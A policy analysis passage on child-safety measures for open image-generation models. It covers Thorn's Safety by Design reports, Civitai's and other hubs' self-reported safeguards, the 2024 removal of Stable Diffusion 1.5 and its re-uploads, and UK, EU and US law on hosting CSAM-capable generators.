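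Neither method had made testing routine by the autumn of 2025. *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (Portnoff, 2025), a presentation given that September, listed the remaining difficulties as legal ambiguity over red-teaming image and video models, a lack of standard test sets, a lack of methods that scale, and reliance on prompting. Reliance on prompting is a problem because a model that refuses or fails on every prompt the tester tried may still respond to one the tester did not think of. Thorn has its own set of test prompts, and says that a model that passes may still belong in Category 2.

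In *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, Kale, Portnoff and colleagues from Thorn and Carnegie Mellon University set out 15 open problems, from choosing training data and designing models to deployment and long-term maintenance. They argue that existing AI safety research makes assumptions that do not match the legal and ethical limits on work against child sexual abuse. Safety researchers normally study a dangerous capability by producing examples of it, measuring them and sharing them with colleagues, but in this field each of those steps may be an offence.

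The UK has legislated to allow lawful testing. In the *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* of November 2025, the Home Office accepted that companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they tested for this capability. It proposed letting a minister authorise particular people or organisations to test AI models without committing the relevant offences. The minister could attach conditions, charge fees and withdraw the authorisation, and testers who broke the conditions could be fined. The power also covers testing for extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images.

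The measure became law in the Crime and Policing Act on 29 April 2026, but the Act does not itself license anyone to test. Ministers must first make regulations, which Parliament must approve. Much of the Act was not yet in force that summer. Only certain provisions took effect on 29 June, according to the law firm DWF's briefing *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The defence also covers only UK offences. A hub that wanted to use it would need its own authorisation or results from an authorised body.

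The same Act makes it an offence to adapt, possess or supply an image generator optimised for CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years. The UK government's factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), explains that the offence targets people who optimise models for this purpose and will not criminalise AI developers. The offence therefore covers roughly what the paper calls Category 2c. Hosts still decide what to do about models in 2a and 2b, which include the general-purpose ones.

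### What Civitai did and did not do

Civitai, Invoke and Metaphysic agreed to report their progress every three months, and the other eight companies once a year. Thorn later moved all eleven to annual reports (Thorn, 2025). The first of these covers the year to April 2025, so its figures are well over a year old.

Civitai matters most here because distributing other people's models is its main business. It also lets users run some models on its own servers, and most of its figures come from that service. The January 2025 figures are from *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (Portnoff, 2025) and Thorn's summary of it, and all are running totals since April 2024.

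| Civitai's reported totals | January 2025 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Violating prompts detected | 252,511 | 338,292 |
| Warning messages shown to users | 1,262,555 | 1,691,460 |
| User reports about models | 11,048 | 13,156 |
| AI-generated CSAM found in outputs and reported to NCMEC | 178 | 191 |
| Models optimised for AI-generated CSAM removed | 183 | 258 |

By April 2025, Civitai was filtering prompts and had begun scanning the images its servers produced. Users could report models but had to supply evidence that the model had generated the offending picture. When Civitai confirmed a report, it added the model to an internal hash list, blocked new uploads of the same file and checked its existing collection every day. It had banned tools meant to undress people in photographs. It had restricted some models to its own servers, as the paper recommends for models that nobody can fix.

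Civitai had not taken the steps closest to the paper's demands on third-party hosts. Portnoff and Simpson report that it had not begun testing new models before listing them, and that it had no process for assessing the models it already hosted and no child-safety section in its model cards. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its derivatives, it was testing a small add-on that suppresses a chosen concept in the model's output. It had applied the add-on to one series of models and hoped to extend it to the rest.

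Civitai blamed its missing tests on a lack of automated testing technology and hardware, and expected to launch a trial system later in 2025. This is a reasonable excuse given the legal obstacles, but it does not explain the missing model-card section. The paper proposes that section precisely because hosts cannot test, and says a single organisation can introduce it alone. Civitai said it had not found a format that would neither burden honest users nor guide offenders to the models with the fewest safeguards. The second worry is serious, since a public card stating that a model has no filter could attract offenders. But Civitai could have collected the answers privately and used them only to decide what to host.

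The totals are hard to interpret. By Civitai's account, the prompts it had detected by January were 0.027 percent of all requests, which implies more than 900 million requests. Among the images made in response, it confirmed fewer than 200 cases of AI-generated CSAM. The filters may have stopped nearly everything before the model produced a picture, or the scanning may have missed a lot. Civitai said its image detectors were 75 to 80 percent accurate but didn't say whether the errors were mostly misses or false alarms. None of these figures covers what people generated on their own computers with models downloaded from the site.

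At least one total also fell, which a running total should not do. In October 2024 Civitai reported having prevented more than 400 attempts to upload models optimised for AI-generated CSAM, but the annual report gives 380 for the whole period since April 2024. Civitai may have changed how it counts or corrected an error. Portnoff and Simpson do not comment on the discrepancy.

### The other signatories

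Invoke had reported 3,302 violating prompts to NCMEC by April 2025, up from 73 in its first report the previous October. It used Thorn's hash list to block models built for abuse, but no upload to its online service had ever matched the list. Offenders may avoid commercial services, as the Internet Watch Foundation has found on some forums, or their files may not have been on the list. Invoke also offers free software that people run themselves, and it could not measure how they used it.

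Metaphysic makes visual effects for film studios and lets nobody outside the company use its models. Following Safety by Design is easier for it than for a hub in almost every respect. It had audited all its training data and found no CSAM, but it had not started assessing its models for abusive capabilities before putting them into use.

Google said that in 2025 it found CSAM in training datasets before training models on them, and that it reported the cases to NCMEC. This supports Thiel's suspicion that the problem was not limited to LAION. Mistral AI relied on Black Forest Labs for image generation and had not confirmed what safeguards that company used. Anthropic, Mistral AI and OpenAI said they did not host outside developers' models, so the paper's requirements for third-party hosts did not apply to them.

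### Companies marking their own work

Portnoff and Simpson collected all of this from the companies themselves, through surveys and some interviews, and state that Thorn did not confirm, investigate or audit any of it. Companies could submit an existing transparency report instead of answering the survey, and those that answered could choose whether Thorn would describe the gaps between their promises and their actions. Civitai agreed to this, and as a result looks worse than companies that declined, or than Hugging Face, which had not promised any reports.

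Thorn is not fully independent of the companies it reports on. It supplies detection tools to some of them, including OpenAI, and several signatories helped write the paper it uses to assess them. Still, it repeatedly published Civitai's failings, including the company's admission in October 2024 that it had made no further progress because of "other work priorities". Companies would probably not invent such unflattering answers, so the reports are more believable about what companies have not done than about how well their safeguards work.

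Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), a review of the first year, presents the blocked prompts and removed models as proof that the approach "is effective" when companies apply it rigorously. The figures show that companies acted, but not that less abuse material exists as a result, since an offender whom one service turns away can use a downloaded model instead. The review is more persuasive about what was missing. It describes model hubs and search engines as "untapped chokepoints", because hubs do not consistently evaluate models before offering them, and calls for independent assessments that can find what a company's own staff miss.

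Thorn has always planned to supplement self-reporting by publishing reports to create public pressure, turning the principles into technical standards that outside auditors can check, and advising lawmakers. In 2024 it led the creation of a working group at the IEEE, the engineering body behind the Wi-Fi standard, and in September 2025 the group voted to send its draft to a ballot. In December 2025 Thorn and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published a joint safety protocol. According to AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, the protocol sets out practical steps for model hosting services as well as developers.

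A standard would help with one weakness of the reports, which is that each company decides what to count and how. An auditor could easily check whether a hub requires model cards, answers user reports and compares uploads with a hash list. Testing whether the hub's models can produce CSAM would be harder, because the auditor would face the same legal risk as the hub. The IEEE document is also a "recommended practice", which companies can ignore unless a law or contract requires them to follow it.

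## Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Hugging Face and Civitai: the demand for removal and its results

In the summer of 2024, two AI safety specialists asked Hugging Face and Civitai why they still offered Stable Diffusion 1.5 for download. Eight months earlier, Thiel had recommended ending the model's distribution where feasible unless someone added safeguards, and the Safety by Design paper implied much the same. Within days of the specialists' question, the model's original page on Hugging Face was gone, though other users have since uploaded copies to the site.

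### Who built it and who paid

According to Thorn's case study for Partnership on AI, Runway built the model on research it had done with CompVis, a group at the Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich, using computing power from Stability AI. Stability AI and Hugging Face had both helped fund LAION-5B, which supplied the model's training data, and Hugging Face later hosted the model.

The model's developers, Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser, described its training in the *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, which survives on Hugging Face as a user's copy. They started from the weights of version 1.2 and trained them for another 595,000 steps on LAION-Aesthetics, adjusting them slightly at each step based on a batch of pictures. Version 1.4 was also built from version 1.2 and trained on the same selection of pictures, so most of the case against 1.5 applies to 1.4 too, although the campaign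 concentrated on 1.5.

Rombach and Esser intended the model for research only. They wrote that its training data contained adult material and that it was "not fit for product use without additional safety mechanisms and considerations". They had also seen the model memorise duplicate pictures that nobody had removed from the data. Thiel worried about this kind of memorisation when he found repeated images of the same victims.

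### Questions in August 2024

David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and Dave Willner asked the questions. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy had presented their project to Thorn in May. Thorn advised them for several months and gave them an advance copy of its case study in August, so their essay and the case study are not independent assessments.

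Harris and Willner published the results in IEEE Spectrum as *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). Jeff Allen, a data scientist at the Integrity Institute, had found for them that Stable Diffusion 1.5 had more than six million downloads from Hugging Face in a month, more than any other image generator there. Probably far fewer people downloaded it, since a program may download the model again whenever it starts on a new machine.

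Each company had an answer that placed responsibility elsewhere, or gave no answer.

| Company | Its part in Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Its reply to Harris and Willner |
|---|---|---|
| Stability AI | Paid for computing power | It did not release or maintain version 1.5, and its later models have safeguards |
| Runway | Released the model | None |
| Hugging Face | Hosted Runway's page | It does not tolerate CSAM, and it encourages people to use a safer variant |
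| Civitai | Hosted the model and hundreds of derivatives | It does not know what the training data was, and would remove the model only on evidence of misuse |

Civitai's reply is the hardest to accept. The model card named the LAION data, and Thorn and the Stanford Internet Observatory had published evidence of misuse in June 2023. Civitai had also co-written the Safety by Design paper, which does not require evidence of misuse before hosts act. The company may have meant evidence against the particular file on its site, but a base model that people run on their own computers seldom leaves such evidence.

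When Harris and Willner checked Hugging Face again just before publishing, the model was gone. Hugging Face told them it had not taken the model down and suggested they ask Runway. Thorn thought Runway was probably responsible but could not confirm it. ABC News confirmed that Runway had removed the model on Thursday 29 August. The next day, Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation of research models and code that have not been actively maintained".

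Harris and Willner considered the removal a triumph and said it came "seemingly in response to our questions". Harris had written to Runway days before, so the questions may well have hastened the removal, but Runway has not said so. McDowell did not mention Stable Diffusion 1.5 when describing the company's current practice in May 2026. Runway now says it screens sexual content involving children or adults out of its training data, which is stricter than removing CSAM alone.

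### The copies that came back

Thorn found that GitHub and Civitai, which also hosted outside developers' models, had not done the same. By 2026, the model was available again on Hugging Face, on several pages unconnected with Runway. One page has a copy of the model card, with a notice that the page is a mirror of Runway's deprecated one. On a second page, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, the uploader says that it is an archival copy, made because Runway took the original down, and that the model is several generations out of date. A third page, *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, offers a version for other software, converted from yet another re-upload.

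While preparing the case study, Thorn noticed what looked like a copy of LAION-5B on Hugging Face and reported it. Hugging Face contacted the uploader, followed its moderation process and then disabled access to the dataset. A dataset with links to illegal pictures is a clearer case than a model, because the links lead directly to the pictures. Still, if Hugging Face had agreed with Thorn about Stable Diffusion 1.5, it could have treated the re-uploads of the model the same way.

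### Thorn's case for taking it down

Thorn's most unusual argument is that the abuse images in the training data helped shape everything the model produces, including harmless pictures, because they altered its weights, however slightly. Harris and Willner write that even benign use of the model "inherently revictimizes" the children in those images. Tech Policy Press' *LAION-5B, Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the Original Sin of Generative AI* (2024) compares generative AI to Omelas, Ursula K. Le Guin's fictional city, whose abundance depends on the suffering of one hidden child.

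Thorn is making a claim about complicity. A few illegal pictures among many millions very likely made no noticeable difference to a drawing of a landscape, but people can still reasonably object to profiting from abuse images. The existence of other copies doesn't excuse a host, which is responsible for what it distributes.

However, the argument applies to every model whose developers used the original LAION-5B, including models that never leave a company's servers. ABC News names Midjourney among the image generators that drew on LAION. Anyone who accepts this argument against Hugging Face should also want closed models retrained, and Harris and Willner do ask companies in general to remove models trained on CSAM from their platforms.

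(Thorn also appeals to memorisation, but the paper it cites is about language models. Rombach and Esser's own observation would have been better evidence.)

Thorn calls Stable Diffusion 1.5 "definitively capable" of producing CSAM and says leading technology companies and child-safety advocates agree that hosts should withdraw such models until someone adds mitigations. The model's capability is easier to establish than the consensus. Thorn's source for the consensus is the Safety by Design paper, which Thorn led. Civitai helped write that paper but kept the model, so the agreement was weaker in practice than Thorn's account suggests.

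Thorn acknowledges that newer models can be misused too, but it considers version 1.5 a uniquely high risk, partly because of its training data. But any generator trained on a broad collection of web pictures without strict filtering has probably learned from both adult content and pictures of children. If a host removes Stable Diffusion 1.5 because of its capabilities, it would also have to remove other models with the same capabilities.

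Thorn's proposed remedy fits the argument about victims better than the argument about capability. Thorn would let hosts restore the model once someone had rebuilt it without CSAM in the training data, and Harris and Willner set the same condition. But a rebuilt model could still produce CSAM through compositional generalization. Elsewhere in the case study, Thorn advises developers not to train a model on both adult content and pictures of children, and hosts would also need to require this.

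It is also hard to see who would rebuild the model. According to the model card, training the first Stable Diffusion models took 150,000 hours of processor time, and Runway had stopped maintaining version 1.5. Even if someone did rebuild it, researchers repeating earlier experiments would still need the original weights. So although Thorn describes the removal as temporary, it would probably be permanent.

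According to Thorn, offenders prefer derivatives of Stable Diffusion 1.5. This distinguishes it from other capable models and is the best reason to start removals with it. But hobbyists and informal groups make most of those derivatives, and a complete derivative contains all the weights it needs, so it keeps working after the base model's page is taken down.

Thorn concedes much of this. It thinks that even if the original developers had cleaned their data and followed every other good practice, the effect would have been limited unless the hobbyists who trained the model further did the same. It still considers the developers' precautions crucial, "but not sufficient on their own". Thorn was discussing how the developers built and released the model, but its point applies even more strongly to withdrawing the model two years later, when huge numbers of people already had copies.

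Removal from a major hub could still make the model harder for newcomers to find, and fewer people might build new derivatives. Nobody appears to have measured whether this happened after August 2024. Thorn recommends publishing the prevalence of abuse material before and after such measures, partly because many hobbyists doubt that the measures work. Its account of hobbyists' views rests on anecdotal observation, and it admits that it had not spoken to them directly.

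### The case for hosting

Hugging Face did not answer directly when Harris and Willner asked why it hosted the model. Civitai has defended openness mainly as a general value. When it lost a cloud provider in December 2023, it told users it wanted another that "believes in the open source way". Its chief executive, Justin Maier, has argued that less than 20 percent of the site's content is "PG-13 or above", according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich later found that people used Civitai primarily for pornography. Pornography of consenting adults is generally lawful, though, so most uses of these models could still be legal.

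Lawful use of Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a good reason not to treat everyone who downloads it as a suspect. It doesn't determine whether a host should keep offering the model, because people can still make pictures with other models if the host removes it. By 2024 the inconvenience to ordinary users was probably modest, and it has decreased since as better models have appeared.

In the model card, Rombach and Esser listed more specific reasons for release, namely studying a model's limitations and biases and learning how to deploy potentially harmful models safely. Researchers can examine a model far more closely when they have its weights than when they can only use it over the internet. Thiel's audit of LAION-5B is an argument for this kind of openness. However, much of the research benefit would remain if a host gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them.

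### Suppliers and payment companies

Civitai conceded more to businesses it depended on than to the appeals over Stable Diffusion 1.5. The cloud provider OctoML had been generating images for Civitai's users, and 404 Media reported that OctoML executives had said some of them "could be categorized as child pornography". OctoML filtered sexual images and then ended the relationship in 2023. Civitai introduced an automatic safeguard to keep children out of images with mature themes, and had applied it to more than 1.4 million images by that evening. The safeguard worked only on Civitai's own service, not on models that people downloaded.

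The disputes of 2025 were mostly about other material: extreme but often lawful adult content, and sexual images of real adults made without their consent. In April, Civitai banned several kinds of sexual content and stopped users from earning money with the likenesses of real people, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Its card processor left anyway. Civitai paused card payments from 23 May, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*, and told users that processors still considered the site "outside their comfort zone".

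Also in May, Civitai banned all models of real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* attributes the ban to payment pressure and new laws in the United States and Europe. Another hub, Tensor.Art, restricted pornographic and celebrity models in July under the same payment pressure, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. When card payments returned that October, Civitai (2025) offered them on a separate site without adult content and promised that the main site would stay "freedom-first".

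Users organised to save models that Civitai was deleting. Wagner and Cetinic counted at least 50,000 deleted models of real people. Their data helped a reporter find more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, as described in 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Hugging Face did not respond to the reporter's questions. Its content policy banned unlawful material and sexual content made without explicit consent, but did not explicitly forbid models that reproduce a real person's likeness.

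Most of these models depicted female celebrities, so the episode is not evidence about CSAM, but it is relevant to what happens when one hub acts and another does not. The reporter found only about a tenth as many models as Civitai had deleted, and the uploaders had given them generic names, so searching Hugging Face for the person's name would not find them. Civitai's ban therefore made the models harder for casual users to find, while members of the archiving group could still get them.

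Civitai kept Stable Diffusion 1.5 on its site despite this pressure. In July 2025 Stability AI banned the use of its models to make sexually explicit content, and Civitai withdrew the company's core models from its online generator. Version 1.5 remained available and usable, according to Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025).

### What the law requires of a host

The UK's new offence for image generators depends on the model's purpose. Under the Crime and Policing Act, it covers a program, file or service "made or adapted for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of" child sexual abuse images. This would include a model fine-tuned on CSAM, but not Stable Diffusion 1.5, because its developers made it for general use. Thorn says the models offenders use most are derivatives trained further on adult pornography, and the offence probably would not cover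 these either, unless their makers intended them for CSAM.

A host commits no offence by storing a user's upload if it did not know what the file was and promptly removes it, or disables access, once it does know. The offence does not require hosts to test models or search for illegal ones. But a host that knowingly leaves a CSAM generator online could be prosecuted, which partly answers the IWF's 2023 question of whether anyone could make a legitimate site take one down. The offence applies to companies as well as individuals, as Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* notes, and managers who consent to it or connive at it are personally liable. The provisions on conduct abroad extend to companies incorporated in the UK, but Hugging Face and Civitai are American, so a prosecutor would probably have to show that they had supplied the model within the UK.

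The official online text still listed these sections as not in force in August 2026. In October the Home Office published police guidance, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), but it concerns separate offences for "nudification" tools and is not evidence that the CSAM offence is in force.

The EU's AI Act has banned nudification apps since 2 December 2026, and the ban also covers AI-generated CSAM, according to a European Commission announcement that month. It is less clear whether the ban covers a general-purpose model stored on a hub, because the Act's prohibitions concern AI systems and its original 2024 text treats a model as one component of a system. The EU has also been revising its directive on child sexual abuse, which deals with criminal offences, and in October 2026 the IWF was still urging the EU to act. The final wording will determine whether the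 directive covers only models made for abuse.

As of early 2026, the United States had no specific federal offence of making or hosting a CSAM image generator. Federal law focuses on the images, and its treatment of them also differs from British law. In November 2026 a forensics specialist argued in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) that an American ruling on AI-generated abuse images would not stand in the UK. An American host must deal with illegal pictures on its servers, but existing law would probably apply to the weights only if a court accepted that they are a copy of the abuse images in the training data. Harris and Willner suggested making it illegal to provide any AI system that can produce CSAM. That would cover Stable Diffusion 1.5, along with many newer general-purpose models that the British offence does not cover.
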